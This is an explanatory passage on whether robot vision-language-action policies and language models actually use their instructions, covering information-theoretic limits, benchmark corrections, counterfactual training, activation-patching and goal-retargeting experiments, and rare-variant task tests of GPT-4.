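This is how much the action tells you about the instruction, beyond what the scene already told you. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also how much the instruction tells you about the action. Entropy over a list of instructions can't be negative, which means that

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If every scene in the recordings goes with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is 0 bits, and the instruction adds nothing to the prediction of the action. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, as in Goal, the instruction can add at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information about the action. It adds that much if each movement reveals which instruction the robot had.

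The limit can be close to zero even when a scene has more than one task. If 99% of the recordings in a kitchen show a robot closing the drawer and 1% show it opening the drawer, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and a policy that always closes the drawer matches 99% of the recordings. The policy's failure to open the drawer would barely affect the average, as with the taxi's rare trips to the airport.

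The inequality describes the recordings, so it doesn't determine how a trained network will behave. When the limit is 0 bits, a policy that reads the instruction and one that ignores it can fit the recordings equally well. Training favours neither, so the network might still respond to language because of its earlier training on text. A high limit doesn't guarantee that a policy understands the instructions either. In Goal, a policy could reproduce every recording by treating the ten sentences as labels, each attached to a memorised movement.

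### An error in the LIBERO-PRO tests

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the policies π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use instructions as labels. They used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with reworded instructions, altered objects, swapped positions and new tasks. They first had to correct a mistake in how the benchmark delivers instructions.

For reworded instructions and new tasks, LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside a task file, but the released evaluation code reads the instruction from the file's name, which still contains the old one. The policy therefore receives the original instruction while the code checks for success at the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

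The uncorrected code gave the policy the original instruction even when the test called for a new task or different wording. Its scores for new tasks therefore don't show whether a policy follows instructions, because one that followed them perfectly would carry out the old task and fail. Its scores for reworded instructions don't show this either, because the policy never received the new wording. Zhou and colleagues reported that models' performance nearly collapsed on changed tasks and seemed stable when the wording changed. If their scores came from the released code, neither result is reliable evidence about how the models respond to language. The appendix that describes the correction doesn't mention the nonsense instructions, so it's unclear whether those ever reached the policy.

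The tests with swapped positions are unaffected because they keep the original instruction. Zhou and colleagues reported 38% success for π0.5 on Goal when positions changed, close to the 34% that Chen and colleagues later measured.

With the correction in place, π0.5 scored as follows:

| Suite | Original tasks | Reworded instruction | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 98% | 47% | 53% |
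| Object | 99% | 99% | 18% | 11% |
| Goal | 96% | 95% | 34% | 21% |
| Long | 92% | 91% | 9% | 17% |

The policy performs well when instructions are reworded, so the earlier impression of stability was right for this model. It does much worse on new tasks, although it doesn't fail completely. GR00T-N1.7 shows the same pattern and succeeds in at most 2% of attempts when positions are swapped.

The new tasks are feasible, so impossible requests can't be the main reason for π0.5's low score. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the target object's name from the instruction and gets the objects' exact positions from the simulator. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the new tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%. The program isn't a fair competitor, because it has information that the policy lacks.

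Rewording an instruction leaves the correct action the same, but swapping positions or giving a new task is a counterfactual change, meaning that a different action becomes correct. A policy that always repeats what it did in training can get a decent score on a benchmark that averages over both kinds of change.

### Familiar movements for new requests

Success rates don't show what the robot did when it failed. Chen and colleagues therefore designed 381 further tests for π0.5 and had a person watch each attempt and classify it:

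| Suite | Tests | Original task | Another training task | Mixture | Requested change | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the attempts, the robot performed the original task, another task from training or a mixture of familiar movements. It carried out the requested change, at least approximately, in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. A second person independently classified 117 of the attempts and agreed 91% of the time on whether the movement was familiar.

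The 27% figure is inflated by 90 tests in which the change was small enough that the familiar behaviour could still be correct, for example when the target had moved by ten centimetres. In the other 291 tests, the robot followed the requested change only 29 times (10%).

Chen and colleagues call this problem *instruction-action binding*. In their account, the robot uses the instruction to select a familiar movement and its cameras to adjust that movement to the scene, but it doesn't combine the two to work out what the task now requires.

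In nine tests on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues swapped the object named in the instruction with another one, then moved the other object ten centimetres from the usual spot. All nine times, the robot reached for the wrong object at its new position, so it can't have been replaying fixed coordinates. It could see where the object was, but it wasn't using the pictures to find the one the user had named.

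The best evidence that words select a movement comes from Goal, which accounts for 44 of the 59 switches to another training task. When its instructions were changed in several ways at once, the robot performed a different training task in 21 of 30 attempts. The scene stayed the same, so a policy that ignored the words should not have switched. Chen and colleagues could also redirect the arm by replacing part of the network's internal state, which supports their account.

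In the other suites, the evidence is more ambiguous. For example, when the instruction in Spatial gave a different destination, the robot still used the original placement in all 30 attempts, as would a policy that ignored the instruction. This is consistent with the information limit. A policy must use the instruction, at least as a label, to reproduce the recordings in Goal, while in the other suites the scene can be enough.

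Likewise, once the instruction is known, the scene can help a policy predict the action only to the extent that the action still varies. In the LIBERO recordings, an instruction usually goes with one narrow set of movements, so a policy can fit them without learning how the correct movement depends on the layout. More recordings of the same kind don't help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original recordings, and in every suite its scores on swapped positions and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below its score on the original tasks.

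### Instructions about how to move

Users may also want to tell a robot how to do a task, for example by asking it to hold a carrot by the green end. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions with five VLAs on simulated pick-and-place tasks. They had another AI model watch videos of failed attempts and write a one- or two-sentence correction for each. When they checked 50 of the corrections by hand, 44 described the actual failure.

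They then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways. One was a plain retry, with the original instruction and new random numbers for the action head. Another added the correction. The third added a reversed correction, which told the robot to move right instead of left, for instance. The share of failures that turned into successes was:

| Models | Failed attempts | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
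|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Corrections rescued fewer attempts than trying again did. That comparison is slightly unfair to the corrections, because the corrected attempts reused the random numbers that had led to the failure. Comparing the correction with its reverse is more informative, because both used the same random numbers. The difference between them was only one point for the general VLAs. It was a little larger for the other two models, one of which was LangForce, but either difference could have been due to chance.

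The robots succeeded less often when another model watched them and kept adding an instruction for the next step. Average success fell from 69% to 57% for the general VLAs, and from 63% to 46% for the two models designed to follow instructions. Some of the advice may have been wrong, since the adviser had to judge the situation while the robot was moving.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data were partly responsible. A recording normally has one instruction, which stays the same while the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. The instruction identifies the task, but not why the arm moves left at one moment and down at the next. So the researchers divided 43,771 existing recordings into segments and added a sentence describing the movement in each segment, for a total of 272,662 sentences. They then trained all five models further on these sentences, and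 trained control versions on the original instructions.

To test whether the robots now responded to corrections, they compared the arm's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. The first path went further in the specified direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for the original models and the controls. A model that ignored the corrections would score about 50%. Constant advice now lowered success by 2 points instead of 13. But corrections still rescued slightly fewer failures than plain retries (12.1% versus 14.4%).

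The new skill was narrow. Park and colleagues built three tasks in which only the instruction contains the necessary information. In one, a transparent barrier that the cameras can't see blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. The models with the extra training sometimes moved the carrot successfully, but the gripper crossed the barrier every time. In the other two tasks, the instruction says which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. In their successful attempts, these models followed that part of the instruction 35% and 44% of the time, no better than the 50% expected by chance.

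Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and few mentioned parts of objects. A model trained on them learned to respond to "move left" but not to "by the green end". The tests were small, with 24 attempts per model per task. One of the five models never succeeded in moving the carrot with the barrier in place, and the other four crossed the barrier whenever they succeeded.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

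The proposed repairs differ in whether they give the policy new examples in which the instruction or the scene changes the correct action:

| Repair | What it changes | Adds examples in which the correct action changes? |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | The training objective | No |
| LIBERO-Plus training set | Adds varied recordings | Yes, when the target moves; no, when only lighting or wording changes |
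| Sentences for each segment | Adds words to existing recordings | In part: the words now change with the movement, but the movements are the same |
| Paired counterfactual training | Adds new scenes and trains on matched pairs | Yes |

LangForce rewards the policy for actions that make sense only in light of the instruction. It compares the policy's probability for an action, π(a | v, ℓ), with the probability p(a | v) of that action when only the scene is known. By the rules of probability, the log of their ratio can be written in terms of the instruction:

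log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. Suppose a scene allows two equally likely tasks and the action reveals which one the robot is doing. The probability of the correct instruction rises from 0.5 to 1, so the score is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. If the scene already determines the instruction, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

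To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned placeholders to the input, which collect information for the action head. Each item in the input can draw only on the items before it. In one pass, the placeholders come before the instruction, so they collect information only from the images. In the other, they come after it and can also draw on the words. Training improves the action predictions from both passes and also adjusts the placeholders to make the instruction easier to predict. When the robot is working, it uses only the second pass, so the method doesn't slow it down.

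Average success on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training recordings, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The placeholders alone accounted for about two of the eleven percentage points gained. On RoboCasa, average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a physical arm, success at picking up four kinds of vegetable rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. With a red block, a colour missing from the robot's own training demonstrations, it rose from 2 to 9 out of 30.

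LangForce is still subject to the information limit. Averaged over the recordings, its exact score is the mutual information I(ℓ; a | v), which is at most H(ℓ | v). If the scene always determines the instruction, the exact score is zero and provides no training signal. LangForce may still help because real recordings contain some ambiguity and the network's estimates are imperfect. For the physical block tests, Lian and colleagues also kept several colours in view during training, so those recordings required the policy to use the instruction.

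Their attempt to measure the effect directly is less convincing. They measured how well the models could predict an instruction in Goal from the scene alone. The average error was 9.5 *nats* per token for LangForce and 8.5 for the standard model. A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is about 1.4 bits. They interpret the higher figure as a healthy level of uncertainty. But a choice among ten equally likely instructions involves only about 2.3 nats of uncertainty for the whole sentence. Both models' predictions are far more uncertain than that, so LangForce's higher error isn't clearly an improvement.

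Lian and colleagues describe collecting ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing recordings. Fei and colleagues' wider training set shows why variety alone may not be enough. With more than 20,000 varied recordings, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 81.0% to 85.8% with reworded instructions. The rewordings don't change the correct action, so a policy could improve on them while still neglecting the instruction.

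### The same instruction in a different scene

Chen and colleagues aimed their repair at the missing examples. They call it equivariant counterfactual training, and it uses pairs of recordings that have the same instruction but require different movements. For LIBERO, they take an existing recording, mirror the positions of the objects and transform the gripper's path to match. A controller then tries out the new path in the simulator, and the pair is usable only if the task succeeds. The policy trains on both recordings in the same update, with the sum of their ordinary imitation losses:

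L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′).

Here s and s′ are the two scenes, and a and a′ are the movements they require. Since the instruction ℓ is the same in both, a policy can't fit the pair by treating ℓ as a label for one movement and has to use the scene.

The two scenes must also look different to the camera. In an early version for the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. This gave the policy two conflicting movements for almost the same input, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved the problem.

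With the same number of training steps, average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new recordings, which raised success to 56% even when the policy didn't train on them in pairs. Success on new tasks rose from 21% to 28%. In a repeat of the 381 tests, the policy followed the requested change in 48% of attempts, compared with 27% for the official model, though the researchers had also trained different parts of the network in the two models.

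The results on a physical arm separate the kind of data from the amount. Each version of the policy learned from 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. The standard version had all its demonstrations in one layout, while the others had theirs spread across four layouts:

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
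| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Training in several layouts may have made the policy slightly less reliable in the original one, but it made the policy far better at finding objects in new places. A version trained on only a quarter of the single-layout demonstrations did about as badly in new positions as the version trained on all of them.

Suitable pairs already exist in CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, where the same instruction requires different movements in different recordings because the drawer, switch and other fixtures are in different places. Training π0.5 on these recordings in pairs, with no new demonstrations, raised the share of attempts in which it completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of that difference could be chance variation between training runs.

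The repaired policy still isn't equally good at every goal. With swapped positions, it succeeds in 74% of attempts in Spatial and 35% in Long, compared with 98% and 93% in the original layouts. It also remains insensitive to some words. When an instruction in Spatial named a new object, both the official model and the repaired one picked up the black bowl. But when the instruction named a new destination, the official model completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts, according to an automatic check, and the repaired model did so in only 3.

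Every instruction in the Spatial recordings names that bowl, and the mirrored versions keep the same instructions. A policy can therefore fit all of this data without using the object's name. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting examples for the particular distinction a robot needs to make. Here, that would mean scenes where the user sometimes wants the bowl and sometimes wants something else.

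## Replacing the goal inside the network

The humanoid controllers built on forward-backward representations have a designated place for the goal, the list z. Other trained networks might also have a place for the goal among their *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, even though nobody designed one. If so, someone could overwrite the goal there and keep the network's skills, even if the network doesn't follow its instructions.

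### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed replacing a network's internal goal as a way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He assumed that the network has an internal concept of a suitable goal, such as doing what the user intends, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal and look for a plan to achieve it. With good enough tools for interpreting activations, developers would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal, a strategy he called "just retarget the search".

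Replacing the goal inside the network would remove the risk that the network pursues a different goal from the one its developers chose. It wouldn't help them choose a good goal. Wentworth also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He expects that developers would have to build the target from the network's concepts and repeat the procedure during training.

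Much of the discussion below the post was about the search process. A search can't examine every option, so it needs a way to decide which ones to try first. The algorithm A*, for example, ranks partial routes by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting to point n and h(n), the *heuristic*, is an estimate of the remaining cost. One commenter objected that heuristics are specific to a goal, so anyone who changes the goal must also change the heuristic. Wentworth replied that a search process can produce its own heuristics by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any start and any destination.

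Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for judging who is winning. If its goal instead depended on how many pawns it has, the search would still run, but those methods and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. By the competence test, the program would be much weaker at its new goal.

Search may also have little effect on the outcome. If a network considers only ten plans, the outcome depends mostly on how it generated those ten, and retargeting affects only the choice among them. Wentworth points to people as evidence that retargetable search exists. One person's job, for instance, included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The commenter who raised Stockfish answered that people are still much better at some tasks than others.

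### A maze network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to locate a goal inside a trained policy network. Other researchers had trained the network to take a picture of a maze and steer an agent to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes still headed for that corner.

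In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the point where the routes split. The straight-line distance between the cheese and that point mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps would matter to an efficient agent.

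About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information.

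Changing a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this typical probability per step averaged 0.65 with one edited channel and 0.70 with all 11. Over ten steps, 0.70 corresponds to only about a 3% chance of walking straight to the target, although an agent that takes a wrong turn may still get there later.

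Real cheese in the same place worked better than either edit, which shows that the network can reach that place more successfully than it did with the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

Success also depended on where the new target was. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the edits worked best for targets near the path from there to the top-right corner. The edits raised the probability of reaching targets at every distance from that path, but the probability fell with distance. When the researchers copied in channel values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

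It is also debatable whether these edits change the agent's goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's response to the cheese, the agent often behaved as though there were no cheese. Editing a channel may similarly make the network respond as though the cheese were somewhere else. If so, the agent is still looking for cheese, and only its information about where to find it has changed.

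### Reading the task from a robot's internal state

Robot policies have goals that differ in more than location. In π0.5, the pretrained model passes a set of numbers, called the *cache*, to the action head. Chen and colleagues had found that the policy often performs a familiar task when given a new request. They then tested whether they could tell from the cache which task the robot would perform.

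They took 45 attempts in which an altered instruction had led π0.5 to perform a different training task. For each attempt, they computed the cache for the altered instruction and for each of the ten training instructions, using the same picture of the scene. They then ranked the training instructions by how closely their caches matched the altered instruction's.

The task the robot had performed came first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Guessing would put it first in four or five. Ranking the instructions by their wording put it first in 22, so the cache is a better guide to the robot's choice than similarity of wording. In a control that mixed scenes, the task came first in 7 cases, presumably because differences between the pictures outweighed differences between the instructions.

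### Replacing the task state

The cache can match the robot's choice without causing it, so Chen and colleagues replaced the cache while the robot was working. They used 50 pairs of tasks from the Object suite. In each pair, the first task's scene also contained the grocery item named in the second task.

Every time the policy chose its next movements, the action head received a cache computed from the second task's instruction and opening picture. For GR00T-N1.7, the researchers replaced the equivalent features. Each pair had four runs with the replacement and four without:

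| Outcome | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the new target, state replaced | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| Arm ended nearer the new target, control | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Robot completed the original task, state replaced | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Robot completed the original task, control | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Robot completed the new task, state replaced | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

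The replacement often redirected the arm, but neither model completed the new task even once.

The overall figure for π0.5 is 55%, but for most task pairs the replacement worked either in every run or in none. In 25 of the 50 pairs, all four runs ended nearer the new target, and in 21 pairs none did. For GR00T-N1.7, the numbers were 28 and 19. Of the 19 pairs where the replacement never worked in GR00T-N1.7, 14 also failed in every run in π0.5, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Whether the replacement works therefore seems to depend largely on the two tasks involved, though the experiment doesn't show why.

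The results are also hard to interpret because the cache contains visual information. The replacement gave the action head another scene's picture along with another task's instruction, so the arm may have gone where the new target was in that picture. The picture also didn't update as the arm moved. A robot that can't see the effects of its movements could fail at a task it normally does well, so the lack of successes doesn't show that the skill was missing.

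Two smaller tests separate the effect of the words from that of the pictures. In one, the researchers kept the picture the same, swapped in part of the cache from a different instruction, and examined the next short sequence of movements that π0.5 produced. The movements changed more in the direction of the demonstration for the swapped-in task than in the direction of those for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.18. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

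The other test used recorded pictures from a physical arm. Swapping only the instruction's part of the cache redirected the predicted movement in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the visual part did so in about a fifth. The instruction evidently has a large influence on which movement the policy selects. But the robot did not carry out the new movements in either test, so neither test shows whether it could have finished the task.

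### Playing back a recorded state

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of one task, then played them back step by step while the same policy ran in another scene with another instruction. With playback in the action head of π0.5, the policy's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, leaving out near-ties. The figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model, and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. Success at the current task fell sharply.

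With a blank instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of attempts on the Goal suite. Playing back the pretrained model's activations from runs with the correct instruction raised success to 80%, close to the usual 90%. But the recording came from the same task, so π0.5 may have succeeded just by repeating the earlier movements.

In a test on a physical arm, Grant and colleagues moved a block 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. Because the recording had preserved a place to reach but not the ability to find the block, the arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 runs, picking up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise grasping at nothing.

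Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies' movements are tied to fixed coordinates. This doesn't fully describe π0.5 in normal operation, since it could follow a displaced object in earlier tests by Chen and colleagues. Playback replaced activations that would otherwise have reflected the live images. It also replaced activations in late layers of the action head, which may hold a nearly finished movement more than a goal.

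### Where instructions affect movement

If a network kept its goal in one place, changes to the instruction should affect its behavior mainly through that place. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for such a place in the action heads of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long suite and changed the instructions in five ways.

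Their most direct method was *activation patching*. They ran the model with the changed instruction, restored one layer's activations from a run with the original instruction, and measured how much the prediction error changed. Because this requires a separate run for each layer, they also used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect from how sensitive the error is to small changes in the activations.

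Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Blank instructions also had a strong effect. Synonyms, more general words such as "fruit" for "apple", and names of objects that weren't in the scene had less effect. For GR00T-N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A policy that used the noun to find its target should react very differently to those two changes.

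In π0.5, the effects were concentrated in layer 1, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Changing verbs mattered slightly more than changing nouns. In GR00T-N1.7, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, with strong responses to directions in layers 3, 5 and 7. Changing nouns mattered more than changing verbs. GR00T-N1.7's action head reads the words only at every fourth layer, which may explain a regular pattern in its results.

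The findings for GR00T-N1.7 are more reliable, because the attribution patching estimates closely matched direct patching (a correlation of 0.95). For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and attribution patching gave the largest positive effect to reversed directions, which had a negative effect under direct patching. Direct patching still pointed to the early layers, but neither model showed a single layer through which the whole instruction acts.

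Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. Their results therefore show that a word influenced the movement, but not whether the new movement suited the new instruction.

### Redirecting motion and transferring competence

An edit redirects a system if it changes where the system goes. It transfers competence only if the system also succeeds at the new goal about as often as when given that goal in the usual way, including when the target has moved. The maze network comes closest to this because all its targets require the same skill, finding a way through a maze. π0.5 normally completes about 99% of the tasks in the Object suite, but it completed none when Chen and colleagues replaced its state.

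These failures provide little evidence about Wentworth's proposal, which applies to networks that contain a general search process. The robot policies learned by imitating recordings, and none of these experiments shows that they search for plans.

A fairer test would replace only the information that comes from the instruction, keep the live images, and let the robot finish. If it succeeded, someone could direct its skills to any familiar task by inserting the state from that task. The experiment still wouldn't show that the robot could pursue an unfamiliar goal, because the inserted state would come from a task it had already learned.

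## Language models given rare versions of familiar tasks

A language model receives its goal as text, so anyone can give it an unfamiliar goal by writing an unfamiliar instruction, without changing its weights or activations. Judging the result is harder, because the model may do badly only because the new task is difficult, and nobody trains a specialist model for every instruction to find out.

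Some researchers avoid this problem by writing matched pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair need the same procedure and the same number of steps, but one is common in the text that models learn from and the other is rare. The researchers then use the model's score on the common version, instead of the specialist's score, to estimate what the model should achieve on the rare one.

### One procedure, two instructions

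A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". To decode either word, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract the shift, and add 26 to any result below 1:

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
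| Coded with a shift of 13 | F = 6 | G = 7 | N = 14 | L = 12 |
| Subtract 13 | −7, so 19 = S | −6, so 20 = T | 1 = A | −1, so 25 = Y |
| Coded with a shift of 12 | E = 5 | F = 6 | M = 13 | K = 11 |
| Subtract 12 | −7, so 19 = S | −6, so 20 = T | 1 = A | −1, so 25 = Y |

Shifts of 12 and 13 both take four subtractions and three additions of 26. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text. People on online forums often use this shift, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

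Addition in different number bases also gives matched pairs. To add 27 and 45 in base 10, you start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one ten and 2. You write 2, carry 1 and get 72. In base 9, twelve is one nine and 3, so you write 3, carry 1 and get 73.

### The gaps in 2023 and 2024

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were then OpenAI's main models. The prompt always specified which version of the task to do. GPT-4's scores included:

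| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | Decode a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | Join their second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into "Boar Etruscan" | 39% | 13% |

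The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" instead.

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in a large collection of web text, but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the comparison in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Claude 3 also decoded messages with some rare shifts, but it still did especially well with a shift of 13.

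Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs fell from 74% to 25% when the items in a list were numbered from 1 instead of 0. When the knights and bishops swapped places in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

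A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule, as some robots ignore their instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question for each task that requires the new rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Base | Next number | Two digits, answer only | Two digits, step by step | Two digits, with 16 worked examples | Four digits, step by step |
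|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 60% | 99.9% | 24% |
| 9 | 90% | 23% | 39% | 88% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 11 | 91% | 38% | 57% | 87% | 9% |
| 16 | 100% | 63% | 74% | 89% | 9% |

In base 9, GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number but got most sums wrong. It therefore passed the retraining test and mostly passed the behaviour test, but it was less competent in base 9 than in base 10. Worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap, so part of the skill was available without further training.

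The gap was wider for longer numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised many base-10 results, which would make errors from the extra steps less likely. They also stress that the model could be partly reasoning and partly reciting. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one too, which suggests that some of their skill carried over.

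All these models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how large the gaps are today.

### Whether the rare versions are harder

Wu and colleagues concede that their pairs may not match exactly in difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But GPT-4 did much better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though sums are longer still in base 8 and base 16 needs six extra digits. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because bases 8 and 16 are more common.

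GPT-4 scored 2% on shift ciphers with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3, although a shift of 2 should be easier if the problem is counting further through the alphabet. With rot-13, a model that shifts the letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, because 13 is half of 26. Shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, but GPT-4 decoded them even more reliably.

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting words into alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common. To check whether reversal itself was the difficulty, they also had GPT-4 sort numbers, since web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. It scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Reversal alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the low score on words, although words and numbers differ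 in other ways.

The two formulas give different answers for the same inputs, and one set of answers might be more familiar. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran another version, with inputs chosen so that both formulas gave the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one. This rules out differences between the answers as the cause, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 calculated the common ones. Web pages often give a temperature in both units, so GPT-4 may have remembered pairs of numbers instead of following the procedure that both tasks need.

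The most closely matched comparison uses variants of Pig Latin that differ only in what they add to words beginning with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In a collection of text similar to GPT-4's training data, the researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these variants, respectively. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the variant's frequency, from 23% to 42%, even though the variants treat most words identically.

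The acronym test is less conclusive because the second letter of a word may be harder to pick out than the first, even though the correct answers were the same for both versions and GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

### Why likely text has an advantage

McCoy and colleagues predicted these gaps from the way language models learn. Models train mostly by predicting the next word in Internet text, so they get more practice at tasks that appear there often, just as the taxi practised common destinations more. McCoy and colleagues also expected models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and sometimes when the input is one.

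Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to

P(input | output) · P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor measures how well a decoded sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely that sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits, so the first factor should be 0 for every other sentence, and the second shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities. If it gives a sentence that doesn't fit a first factor above 0, it can output that sentence instead of the correct one because the wrong sentence is more likely in general.

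In one test, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To see how this error could arise, suppose, with invented figures, that "changed" is 50 times as likely as "chanted" in this sentence, and that the model estimates the fit as 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed". The weights are then 0.9 for "chanted" and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 for "changed", so the model gives "changed" a probability of about 74%. If more practice reduced its estimate of the fit for "changed" to 0.001, that probability would fall to about 5%.

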